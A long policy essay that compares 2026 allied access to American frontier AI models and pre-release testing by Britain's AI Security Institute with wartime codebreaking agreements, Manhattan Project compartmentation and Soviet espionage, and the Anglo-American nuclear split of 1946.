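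### Access to frontier AI in 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes issued a joint warning that AI models capable of crippling governments and businesses were close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they said, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. They called for a whole-of-society response and urged company boards to ensure their defences would work in a real incident. About two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, with no exception for the allies who signed the warning. In August ministers from the five countries issued a communiqué in Sydney that addressed timely access.

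Britain already had a form of early access. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, regularly tested new models that the leading American labs voluntarily shared before release. In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the American government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by the Greek news site Enikos. A senior official said that these were American companies and that Washington wanted to make American systems safe before the models went to partners.

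Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a group of American organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee but pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

The Telegraph reported that by 12 October the White House had changed its mind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and American developers could again give AISI early access to their models. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian summary of that report, adds that AISI would receive models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI before release.

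The table compares these arrangements, as far as they are public, with the codebreaking agreement.

| Subject | UKUSA | British testing of American AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the material | The two governments' own agencies | Private companies |
| What they share | All results, as a matter of routine | Models that a company chooses to submit |
| Withholding | Results by mutual agreement; methods after notice and a description | At Washington's request, with no published duty to notify Britain |
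| Third parties | Only with the partner's consent | No published rule that gives Britain a say |
| Security | Common regulations, vetting and lists of cleared people | No published common standard |
| Commercial use | Only with the partner's consent | The models are commercial products |
| Ending the arrangement | Either side may leave on notice | No published terms |

GCHQ and the NSA may well exchange findings about AI models in private, so the public record could understate how much the two governments share. The record does show that AISI's access had little protection. The agencies that signed the 1946 agreement could promise each other material because they produced it themselves. Britain's early access to a model, by contrast, depends on the company that built it and, since September, on the White House.

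The lack of a security standard matters most for the comparison with Australia. The official did not suggest that AISI had leaked anything or guarded models badly. Washington wanted to go first because the companies were American, and AISI could not have changed that by vetting its staff more strictly or securing its computers better. A minister had to persuade the White House, and a later White House could reverse the decision again.

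There is a reasonable argument for testing in America first. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, each additional tester adds a risk of leaks, and delaying allied access gives the US government time to patch its own systems. UKUSA also let a country withhold information when its special interests required, provided it told its partner what kind of information it was withholding. A similar rule for AI would let the United States keep its head start but require it to tell Britain that a model existed, roughly what it could do and when British testers could expect access.

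Britain also has something to trade, as the Americans did with Purple. AISI is one of the best-resourced government testers in the world. In September, its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had only a few dozen technical staff and no permanent director. If AISI finds dangerous abilities that the Americans have missed, shutting it out makes the United States less safe too. The early codebreaking exchanges were also informal and full of suspicion, and BRUSA came more than two years after Sinkov's voyage.

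RAND's security levels would not work as a shared standard for testers because those levels protect model weights, which testers don't need to hold. Testers do learn sensitive information, such as a list of unpatched flaws or a way around the model's safeguards. The 1946 regulations dealt with the same problem by controlling who could know sensitive information.

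## The Manhattan Project: compartmentation and the spies it missed

The codebreaking agencies could set rules for their secrets because they produced those secrets themselves. The ideas behind the atomic bomb, by contrast, came from university physicists in several countries, whose careers depended on publishing and who answered to no common authority. In early 1939, more than three years before the US Army took over the work, a few of them began trying to keep dangerous results out of print.

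### Szilard's campaign

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, and published almost immediately. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had conceived of a chain reaction in 1933, in which each reaction releases neutrons that set off more than one other, and had given his patent application to the British Navy to keep it secret. When he heard about fission in January 1939, he planned to ask Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the physicists most likely to make the connection, to say nothing, but a bad cold delayed him. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each worked out the possibility within about a week of one another.

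Szilard got Fermi to hold back from publishing, but Joliot's team in Paris refused. It published two articles in *Nature* in March and April, and the second showed that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. On 29 April the *New York Times* discussed the possibility of huge explosions, and on the same day German scientists and officials met in secret to discuss fission. Fermi and Joliot had a personal interest in publishing discoveries they had worked hard for. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, objected to secrecy on principle, because he thought science should stand above national disputes.

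Szilard had more success after that, stopping Fermi from publishing his results on graphite and another physicist from publishing the idea of a plutonium bomb. In April 1940 the US National Research Council set up a committee that persuaded most scientists in the country to withhold papers on fission. The *Physical Review* nevertheless published the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, and other physicists protested.

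Graphite is the best test of whether this silence mattered. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material to slow the neutrons down, and graphite does this well. German physicists measured it wrongly and gave up on it, which left them dependent on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Fermi's figures, which Szilard kept out of print, could have corrected the mistake. But Soviet physicists published a correct measurement in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans apparently missed it.

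The silence also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed that prominent names had vanished from the American journals and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. Ord refers readers to a 2015 report by Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, for a detailed analysis of the campaign.

In June 1940 a new defence research body took over the government's uranium committee and adopted the armed forces' rules on classification, clearance and compartmentation. Secrecy, which had relied on persuasion, became mandatory for anyone who worked on a government contract.

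### How the Army guarded 125,000 people

General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took charge of the project in September 1942. At its peak in June 1944, it had about 125,000 contractor staff and several thousand soldiers. Turnover was high, and perhaps 500,000 people worked on it at some point. Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, and Hanford in Washington State produced plutonium. Scientists designed the bombs at Los Alamos, an isolated laboratory in New Mexico, where barbed wire divided the technical buildings from the houses.

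Groves called compartmentation "the very heart of security". According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, employees worked in small teams and could not inspect or discuss other teams' work.

The Army also applied compartmentation to companies. It broke up blueprints so that no recipient could see much of the whole, and it told manufacturers not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place. Plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Inspectors checked contractors' recruitment, letters and filings with the stock market regulator. Most workers did not know exactly what their building produced, and those at Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant received a plausible but false explanation.

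The Nuclear Museum notes that every worker, from scientist to builder, signed a pledge of silence. Since security officers could not explain what the secret was, they appealed to patriotism through films, posters, payroll inserts and stickers on telephones. Staff also monitored some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors not to mention atomic energy or any of a list of substances that included uranium and plutonium. Groves had at first feared such a request might do more harm than good. Near Oak Ridge and Hanford the Army let local papers print some news, because silence about families losing their land would have attracted more attention. It tried to keep Los Alamos out of the press altogether, and from late 1943 censors regularly read the mail there.

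Groves wanted his own investigators, so when the War Department decided to hand domestic counterintelligence to its regional commands, he arranged for a separate detachment of the Counter Intelligence Corps. DVIDS's *CIC Detachment Activates for Manhattan Project (18 DEC 1943)* dates the detachment to December 1943. It drew on 25 officers and 137 enlisted men from the Army's pool and worked with offices in 11 areas of the country. Some agents posed as hotel clerks, painters and gamblers, and others acted as bodyguards to leading scientists.

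The need-to-know rule applied to Congress too. Groves at first paid for the project with money Congress had approved for general Army engineering, but by early 1944 he needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year. In February the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives, and in June he briefed four senators. They got the funding approved while telling almost none of their colleagues about the project. Albert Engel, a congressman who had heard rumours of waste, refused in February 1945 to approve more money on trust. He and four others inspected Oak Ridge in May, when the project had spent most of its $1.8 billion.

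This secrecy postponed the political argument over the project's cost until after the war, and some officials worried about how that argument would go. Szilard recalled that James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, argued for using the bomb partly because Congress would want to know what its two billion dollars had bought.

### What compartmentation cost, and the exception at Los Alamos

Scientists complained about compartmentation more than about any other security rule. Szilard told Congress after the war that it had delayed the bomb by 18 months because nobody had combined what different groups knew about producing uranium-235. His figure is a guess, and he detested the system. Scientists in the American programme had also understood the matter by 1942, so any such delay came mostly before the Army arrived.

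Secrecy contributed to a well-documented delay in the American bomb programme in 1941. British scientists sent Washington the MAUD report, which concluded that a uranium bomb was practical, but the head of the American uranium committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The scientists had spent two years on a kind of bomb that would have fizzled, and learned of the mistake from the British. An Australian physicist from the British programme had to fly over to find out why nobody had replied. The committee was also badly run and short of money, which added to the delay.

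The Army's rules limited, for example, what Los Alamos and the Chicago laboratory that worked on reactors could tell each other. In June 1943 Groves and the two laboratories' directors listed the permitted subjects and named the people who could discuss them. The list excluded production reactors, weapons and the timetable. To discuss the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, or one of his group leaders had to travel to Chicago. Within weeks Oppenheimer was worried that these channels were inadequate. Edward Condon, a prominent physicist, had already left Los Alamos after a month, saying that the policy was like working with "three hands tied behind your back". Groves thought that the rules made work more efficient by keeping people on their own jobs. After the war, the physicist James Franck accepted that the Army had been right to insist on secrecy, but still thought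 that the secrecy had wasted talent and time.

Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to relax the compartmentation rules inside Los Alamos. Scientists could discuss their work across divisions and attend a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's main problems. The remote site and mail censorship were supposed to keep what they shared from leaving the laboratory.

The openness probably helped most in 1944. The laboratory had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun, but found that plutonium from reactors contained an impurity that would set off the reaction too early. The alternative was implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. Designing it required expertise in shock waves, explosives, metallurgy and electronics. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion in August 1944, and the first implosion bomb exploded in a test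 the following July. Scientists who already knew each other's problems could change direction faster, though nobody can say how long the same people would have taken under Groves's ordinary rules. The openness also let a spy at the laboratory learn far more than one at Oak Ridge could.

### What the investigators counted and what they missed

FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* quotes investigation totals from the volume of the Army's internal history of the project that was declassified in 2014.

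| Type of case | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Classified information reaching unauthorised people | Over 1,500 | Mostly careless talk; violators usually received a reprimand and a warning |
| Suspected espionage | About 100 | Investigators found Soviet spying at Berkeley and Chicago, and none by Germany or Japan |
| Suspected sabotage | About 200 | No definite case by enemy agents |
| General investigations of subversion | Over 1,000 | No total published for the results |

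The investigators pursued even trivial cases. In 1943 several ministers in the South preached about the energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, and agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Someone at Oak Ridge drove nails through the power cables of a plant under construction, but the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees.

Germany tried to build a spy network in the United States. According to OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office, the authorities caught most of its agents quickly, and German physicists heard only rumours of an Allied bomb. By that measure the system worked, and the officers who wrote the internal history in 1944 believed it had worked against everybody. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes a page in which they credit prompt action with preventing the loss of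 "any substantial amount" of information.

The Soviet Union had been receiving substantial information since September 1941, when John Cairncross, who later spied at Bletchley Park, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report. The summary may have arrived before most American scientists knew of the report's findings. In early 1943 Soviet physicists learned from spies that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium, which could fuel a bomb. They had believed that natural uranium would not work because they had considered only an even mixture of uranium and the material that slows the neutrons. Learning that the British and Americans were building such reactors was nearly as useful to them as a drawing, because they then thought almost immediately of the right arrangement, with lumps of uranium spaced out in a lattice.

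Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, joined the British bomb programme in 1941 and gave its secrets to the Soviets. He came to Los Alamos with a British team in August 1944 and worked on the theory of implosion. By October 1945 Moscow had his very detailed account of the bomb. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist at Los Alamos, approached the Soviets himself in New York in October 1944. Ord credits him with giving them a detailed description of implosion that month, but also dates the Soviets' first knowledge of the technique to March 1945, so Hall's first delivery may have contained less. Hall also reported on methods for separating uranium. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant who made parts for the explosive lenses in the laboratory's workshop, described the lenses and the device at the bomb's centre that started the reaction.

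Spies also worked outside Los Alamos. George Koval, a radiation officer at Oak Ridge, passed on details of the bomb's starting device, and Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada, supplied samples of purified uranium. By one Soviet estimate, the material passed on totaled 10,000 typed pages. British authorities arrested Fuchs only in 1950, after American codebreakers decrypted wartime Soviet telegrams.

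### Why vetting failed

Groves knowingly accepted security risks when he needed someone badly enough. Oppenheimer had given money to Communist-backed causes, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law were former party members. In June 1943 an Army investigator reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the party. Groves had him cleared in July anyway, as "absolutely essential to the project", and later wrote that no agency responsible only for security would have done so. Groves seems to have been right about him, since Oppenheimer's contribution was enormous and there is no good evidence that he spied. But overriding a bad report on an indispensable physicist means relying on personal judgement, and few physicists were easy to replace.

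The spies at Los Alamos passed the checks for different reasons. The British had cleared Fuchs, and the Americans accepted their word, although he had been a Communist activist in Germany. The Soviets recruited Greenglass in November 1944, after he had started work, and Hall volunteered after he had arrived, so no earlier background check could have found their contact with the Soviets. A check could have found their politics, but many able scientists held left-wing views and the Soviet Union was an ally. Most of the important spies acted from conviction, so investigators had no unexplained wealth to notice.

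Investigators did catch Soviet spying at Berkeley and Chicago. In early 1943, FBI and Army agents found that Communists in Berkeley's radiation laboratory were passing information to the Soviet consulate. The laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted those it could into harmless jobs where it could watch them. In April 1944 the FBI learned that a Soviet agent had obtained technical information through employees of the Chicago laboratory, which dismissed the suspects. The Army posted one man dismissed from Chicago, a reserve officer, to northern Canada, and he took highly classified papers with him. Security officers found the papers in his baggage and had him transferred to the Pacific.

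Investigators had fewer such leads for Los Alamos, and they had other priorities. Groves said after the war that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than disloyal employees. The FBI and Army intelligence also shared responsibility for catching spies and got on badly. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues that the secrecy was aimed at the Axis, the Soviet Union, and Americans outside the project, including politicians; of these, only the Soviet Union penetrated it. The staff who read hundreds of newspapers might have been more useful watching Los Alamos, though nobody knows whether they would have found Fuchs.

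### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the American plutonium bomb, on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. Estimates of how much time spying saved range from none to about three years. Ord reports one to two years as the usual figure. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, thinks its physicists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. Michael Gordin, another historian, doubts that spying saved any time, because the physicists checked and reworked everything the spies sent, but he agrees that the material removed a lot of uncertainty.

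Holloway's estimate seems more plausible than Gordin's doubt, because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one and the news about plutonium in 1943 pointed the programme in the right direction. Besides a design, the Soviets needed uranium, a reactor and a chemical plant. Igor Kurchatov, who led the programme, believed that the uranium they seized in Germany brought their first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. If he was right, that uranium saved perhaps half as much time as all the spies did.

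On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government itself released the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had separated uranium, built reactors and made plutonium. Groves expected his scientists to talk about their work once they returned to their universities. They could discuss what was in the report, but would risk prosecution if they revealed what it left out, above all implosion.

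Ord thinks the report was of fairly little use to the Soviets, who already knew much of its content from spies and used it to confirm what they had been told. Gordin considers it more valuable, because thousands of Soviet engineers who could not see the spies' reports could use it as a textbook. These views are compatible, since Ord is describing what the programme's leaders knew and Gordin is describing what its workforce needed. Both the leaders and the workforce also benefited from an American mistake. The first printing included a sentence about by-products that can choke a reactor, and the second omitted it. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned which problem the Americans wanted to hide.

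### What the spies mean for AI labs

Ord wrote his history partly for people who work on AI, and he draws a pessimistic lesson. Even if a lab became as secure as Los Alamos, he expects its key ideas to reach rivals roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. Its leaders therefore could not plan to build a very powerful system first and then use their lead to make it safe, so he wants safety research to proceed alongside the other work. He accepts that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, such as communist sympathisers at good universities, but suggests that a belief in open technology could motivate leakers in AI. Money might also tempt more people than it did in wartime, because stealing from a company carries a lighter penalty than atomic spying did.

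Ord's range best fits the fastest leaks. Moscow had the summary of the MAUD report about two months after the British finished it. But by Ord's dates, the Americans identified plutonium as a bomb material in May 1940, and the Soviets did not find out until 1943. Leaked ideas also did not end the American lead. Moscow had a detailed description of the implosion bomb in 1945 and needed almost four more years to explode one. For AI, the equivalent delay depends on computing power. A rival that already had enough chips and engineers might use a stolen training method within weeks, while one without them could wait years, as the Soviets did for plutonium.

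RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights makes compartmentation, the measure Groves favoured, its central principle for limiting what any one attack can yield. Compartmentation starts as an informal habit at the report's second level of protection and becomes complete physical separation at the fifth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal an insight, from exploiting unpatched software to seducing an employee. Six are additions to RAND's earlier list for model weights, including approaches to former employees and friendly conversations that draw out technical details. The experts at their workshop worried most about such human sources.

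An imaginary lab illustrates this. One team has a secret recipe that makes training much cheaper, and a researcher on another team, who chooses the training data, needs to know how the recipe responds to different mixtures. At the third level, a colleague who knows the recipe writes her a summary that leaves out how it works. At the fifth, she doesn't know who that colleague is, and the summary reaches her on a storage device that two people must handle together. The lists that Groves drew up for Chicago and Los Alamos in 1943 worked in much the same way. They worried Oppenheimer, and his concern would apply here too, because the author of the summary may not know which omitted detail would have solved the reader's problem.

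The wartime record supports compartmentation as a way to limit damage. Of the tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge, hardly any could have described a bomb, and German intelligence never learned more than rumours. The record is much weaker evidence that compartmentation protects the most valuable ideas. Fuchs's job was to calculate how implosion worked, so even strict need-to-know rules would have given him a large part of what he betrayed. The Soviets also had sources at several sites and could put the pieces together in Moscow. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that an attacker facing fully separated compartments must mount a new operation against each one. That is probably true, but Soviet intelligence was able to mount several.

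AI labs also resemble Los Alamos more than Oak Ridge. They employ a few thousand people, many of whom do research and need to combine ideas from different areas, a difficulty that the RAND report acknowledges at its highest security level. Strict compartments would therefore hinder a lab more than a factory. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the training recipe from the many employees who don't need it, let the researchers who do need it talk freely, and concentrate vetting and monitoring on that small group. Unlike Groves, labs can log who opens a document and mark each copy so that a leaked one identifies its recipient. But an AI coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may reveal one team's methods to another, a problem Groves did not have.

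RAND's top two security levels call for official background checks, which labs might need government help with. These checks would not settle what to do about an applicant like Oppenheimer, or detect someone like Hall, who decided to spy after he had the job.

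## The wartime nuclear alliance with Britain and its end in 1946

In 1940 Britain was ahead of the United States in work on the atomic bomb. In 1943, after a period of telling Britain nothing about the bomb, the United States agreed to admit teams of British scientists. Klaus Fuchs reached Los Alamos with one of these teams in 1944. Congress ended the exchange by law in 1946. In June 2026, when Washington cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models, The Economist compared the decision with that law.

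### How Britain lost its lead

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only 1 to 10 kilograms of pure uranium-235, when other physicists had assumed tons. Their memorandum led to the MAUD report of July 1941, which eventually persuaded Washington to act. In October 1941 Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that the two countries coordinate their programmes or even run them jointly. Churchill did not reply until December, and then offered only a general willingness to collaborate. The British worried that the Americans could not keep the secret, although Cairncross had already given it to Moscow.

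Britain's advantage lasted less than a year. After Pearl Harbor the American programme had far more money, and in July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British one, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset". Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, and his colleague James Conant had already decided they could manage without British help. They also suspected Britain of a commercial motive, because the director of its programme came from the chemical company ICI. Stimson, the Secretary of War, thought a country doing "ninety percent of the work" should share no more than it had to.

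In December 1942 Roosevelt agreed to restrict Britain to information it could use during the war. The Americans stopped sharing anything about bomb design, the properties of plutonium or the production of heavy water. Britain retaliated by keeping its scientists at home, and the Americans then cut off the exchange completely.

British officials estimated that a plant to separate uranium-235 for their own bomb could cost £50 million to build, and that the whole project would need about 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel. The bomb would probably come too late for the war in Europe. The officials unanimously advised approaching the Americans again, and Churchill lobbied Roosevelt from May 1943. By then Bush and Conant had concluded that a few British physicists would be useful after all. In July Roosevelt ordered Bush to resume the exchange.

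### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the terms at a conference in Quebec on 19 August 1943. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) has five articles and uses the British code name, Tube Alloys, for the bomb project.

The United States and Britain promised never to use the bomb against each other. They also promised not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent, which gave Britain a veto over a weapon that the United States was building and paying for. The US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record that on 4 July 1945, at the Pentagon, Field Marshal Wilson said the British government agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan, and the committee took note. Wilson attached no conditions, though he added that Churchill might wish to discuss the matter with the President.

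The third article barred either country from giving information to third parties without the other's consent. In 1944 the Americans discovered that Britain had secretly agreed to share nuclear information with France after the war in return for the use of French patents. They objected, and Britain broke its promise to France. The article could not prevent espionage, and Ursula Kuczynski, a Soviet agent in Britain, reported details of the agreement to Moscow on 4 September 1943, 16 days after the signing. American officials on the project had waited about two weeks to learn its terms.

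Under the fourth article, the President would decide on what terms Britain could exploit atomic energy commercially after the war. Churchill gave up any claim to commercial benefits beyond what the President considered fair. This addressed the suspicion about ICI, but it left the future of a British nuclear industry to a foreign leader's judgement. Churchill accepted these terms because he wanted the knowledge to build British bombs after the war and thought he could get no better deal.

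The fifth article set up the Combined Policy Committee, with three American members, two British and one Canadian. The committee would agree on the work programme, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes over the agreement. Its members and their technical advisers could share all information with each other. Scientists in the two countries could share information freely only if they worked on the same part of the research. The committee would approve separate arrangements, case by case, for sharing information on the design and operation of large plants.

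These last two rules suited Groves because they let him apply compartmentation to an ally much as he did to his own staff. A joint British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal, for example, received data from American research reactors but nothing from the plutonium reactors at Hanford or on plutonium chemistry. The committee met only eight times in its first two years. Even so, British scientists learned a great deal by working inside the American project, and four of them became group leaders at Los Alamos.

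### Promises for after the war

The Quebec Agreement dealt almost entirely with winning the war. On 19 September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and initialled a short memorandum about what would follow the war. They rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb in order to seek international control. They also agreed that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Another clause, included in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), called for enquiries into the activities of Niels Bohr, who favoured openness.

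Hardly anyone in Washington knew about this promise, and after Roosevelt died in April 1945 nobody could find the American copy. Someone had apparently filed it with naval papers, thinking Tube Alloys had to do with guns or boilers. Stimson had to ask the British for their copy. Churchill explained in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* that a special section of the Air Ministry had photographed the document and a trusted officer had flown the copy out. Groves still doubted that the document was genuine.

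In November 1945 President Truman and the new British Prime Minister, Clement Attlee, signed another promise of "full and effective cooperation". They soon disagreed about what it meant. Arneson sets out both positions in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum written for the State Department. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own atomic work during the war for the joint effort and was now entitled to information that would help it catch up. He complained that the Americans cooperated readily on uranium supplies, which benefited them, but much less on information, which would benefit Britain. Truman replied that he had understood the promise to cover only basic science, and that nobody had told him it might mean helping Britain to build a plutonium reactor.

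American officials had other reasons for refusing. The United Nations Charter would have required them to register a new agreement, making it public during talks on international control. They were also reluctant to help put plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack. The negotiations had failed by April 1946, four months before Congress changed the law.

### The McMahon Act

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor, on 1 August 1946. The act prohibited sharing atomic information classed as Restricted Data with any foreign country, including Britain. Its restrictions also bound private researchers in the United States. When the law took effect at the start of 1947, the remaining British scientists lost access to papers they had written only days before. The codebreaking exchange continued under its separate agreement.

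Most members of Congress voted without knowing that Roosevelt had promised Britain anything. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy first heard an oral summary of the Quebec Agreement on 12 May 1947, nine months after the vote. Knowing about it earlier probably would not have led Congress to spare Britain, since the committee's members were furious that a foreign government could veto the use of American bombs and pressed Truman to get rid of the provision. A Soviet defector in Canada had also exposed the British physicist Alan Nunn May as a spy a few months before the Act, which made it very hard for any politician to argue for sharing with Britain.

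The secrecy also hurt Britain. Because only a few officials knew about Roosevelt's promise, it had no defenders in Congress and depended on Roosevelt himself. Truman did not feel bound by it.

### What Britain could still trade

Britain kept one source of leverage, its uranium. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, the two countries divided new ore equally, and Britain's stocks grew far beyond its needs while the American programme ran short. Most of the American aims Arneson lists for the talks that reopened in November 1947 concerned uranium. The United States wanted the British stockpile, a larger share of the ore from the Belgian Congo and British support in negotiations with South Africa.

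The resulting arrangement of January 1948 replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended Britain's veto. The United States got most of the ore, and Britain got an exchange of information in nine limited areas, as far as American law allowed. In practice the Americans shared less than Britain wanted.

By then the British government was building its own bomb. A small group of ministers had decided to do so on 8 January 1947, a week after the McMahon Act came into force. Scientists back from Los Alamos already knew most of what they needed, but had gaps in their knowledge of subjects such as the metallurgy of plutonium. Britain tested a plutonium bomb off the coast of Western Australia on 3 October 1952.

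Ministers had hoped that Britain's first atomic test, in October 1952, would impress the Americans enough to restore the partnership. It didn't, and within a month the United States had tested a hydrogen device many times more powerful. The exposure of Fuchs as a Soviet spy in 1950 had also damaged relations. Britain started work on a hydrogen bomb in 1954 and tested a successful design in November 1957. In 1958 Congress amended the McMahon Act, and on 3 July the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that allowed them to exchange nuclear information, technology and materials. Harold Macmillan, the Prime Minister, called it "the Great Prize".

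Along with the hydrogen bomb, the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 probably contributed by making Washington keener to pool Western research. But Britain's experience after 1952 suggests that testing an atomic bomb seven years after the Americans was not enough. Britain regained full access when it had come close to their current work.

### The comparison with 1946

Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) describes a Commerce Department order of 12 June 2026 that required Anthropic to obtain American approval before any foreign national used its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Two days after the order, The Economist's *Donald Trump’s blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026) first likened it to American restrictions on encryption, then suggested that nuclear technology might be a better analogy. Britain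 shared its early nuclear research with the United States, Congress cut Britain off in 1946, and cooperation resumed only after Britain showed that it could build a bomb itself.

Other commentators chose different precedents. Key's *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* pointed to Trident, the submarine missile system for which Britain already depends on American support. An article from Brookings, the Washington think tank, compared the effect on allies to that of the Snowden leaks, the 2013 disclosures about American surveillance.

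The Economist's parallel is weakest on what the allies had contributed. Britain had supplied the calculation that made the bomb look feasible, sent some of its best physicists, and received two written promises in return. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute helped Anthropic test Fable before its release, and many people from allied countries worked inside American labs. But the labs paid those employees, and no known agreement entitled an allied government to the finished models. Allies had reason to feel badly treated, since many had spent months arranging access to Mythos for government departments and banks, but they could not say, as Attlee could, that the United States had broken its word.

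Whether allies could build their own version is harder to judge. In 1947 Britain had uranium and people who knew how to make a bomb, but it still needed nearly six years to build one. A frontier lab needs enormous numbers of advanced chips, most of them designed by American companies. The Economist quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who doubts an administration that had just refused allies access to Fable would sell them enough chips to train a copy.

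European politicians still responded to the order by calling for independence. Fortune (2026) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. A few weeks earlier, the European Commission had proposed a package worth an estimated €422 billion over ten years for chips, data centres, AI and other software, without settling how to finance it. Allies can also start from models that others have published, an option Britain lacked in 1946. Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) predicts that governments will develop their own tools and may use Chinese code to do it. Such models would cover many needs, but Britain found after 1952 that an ally some distance behind has little to trade.

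The two cut-offs differed most in length. Britain waited more than eleven years after the McMahon Act took effect for a full exchange. The order against Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, and The Economist notes that allies kept their access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model, during that time. One reason the order ended sooner is that the Commerce Department could withdraw it, while only Congress could undo the McMahon Act. Another is that the order hurt Americans, because Anthropic could find no practical way to exclude only foreigners and so switched the models off for everybody. Helen Toner of Georgetown University argued that the policy could not last, because a lab that kept its foreign staff away from its models could hardly do research.

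An easy reversal gives allies little security, since the department can issue another order just as quickly. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the department still has the power to withdraw access. In September the White House then delayed British testing of new models until a British minister persuaded it to change course.

The events of 1942 and 1943 are therefore a closer parallel than the McMahon Act. Officials cut Britain off then, too, by executive decision and partly out of commercial suspicion, and the President reversed the decision within months, after a British leader lobbied him. The comparison with 1946 would be much stronger if Congress banned foreign access to frontier AI by law.

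### A proposal for an allied AI project

Some writers want to prevent such a break by building frontier AI jointly from the start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the American government, its allies and the leading AI companies. The allies would include Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia.

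The proposal is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, which sorts allies into three tiers. A country's tier reflects how much it pays, and determines how much technology it receives and when it gets the aircraft. In the AI version, the partners would together buy a generation of advanced chips, build a data centre in the United States and train one frontier model as a pilot. If that went well, they would do it again on a larger scale. Eventually chipmakers might sell their best chips only to the partnership for a time, which would draw in the private labs without banning their own projects.

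Belfield compares this plan for an allied project with a purely private project and one run by the American government alone. The allied project ranks first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a race, second to the government project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's judgement, and the one for security may be too high. Allied users might reach the finished model through an interface, but Belfield also considers sending its weights to licensed organisations in each country. Thieves could then steal the weights from any of those organisations, just as Chinese hackers stole from the F-35's suppliers.

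The wartime alliance also raises doubts about how much influence the allies would have. Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions after notifying or consulting its partners, who could leave if they disagreed. He contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, in which he thinks allies had no say. But Britain formally had more say in that project than he expects partners to have, with two seats on the governing committee and a veto over the bomb's use. These rights did not protect Britain after the war, because the Americans already had what they needed from British physicists. Britain did have some leverage in 1947 through uranium, because the Americans needed more of it every year.

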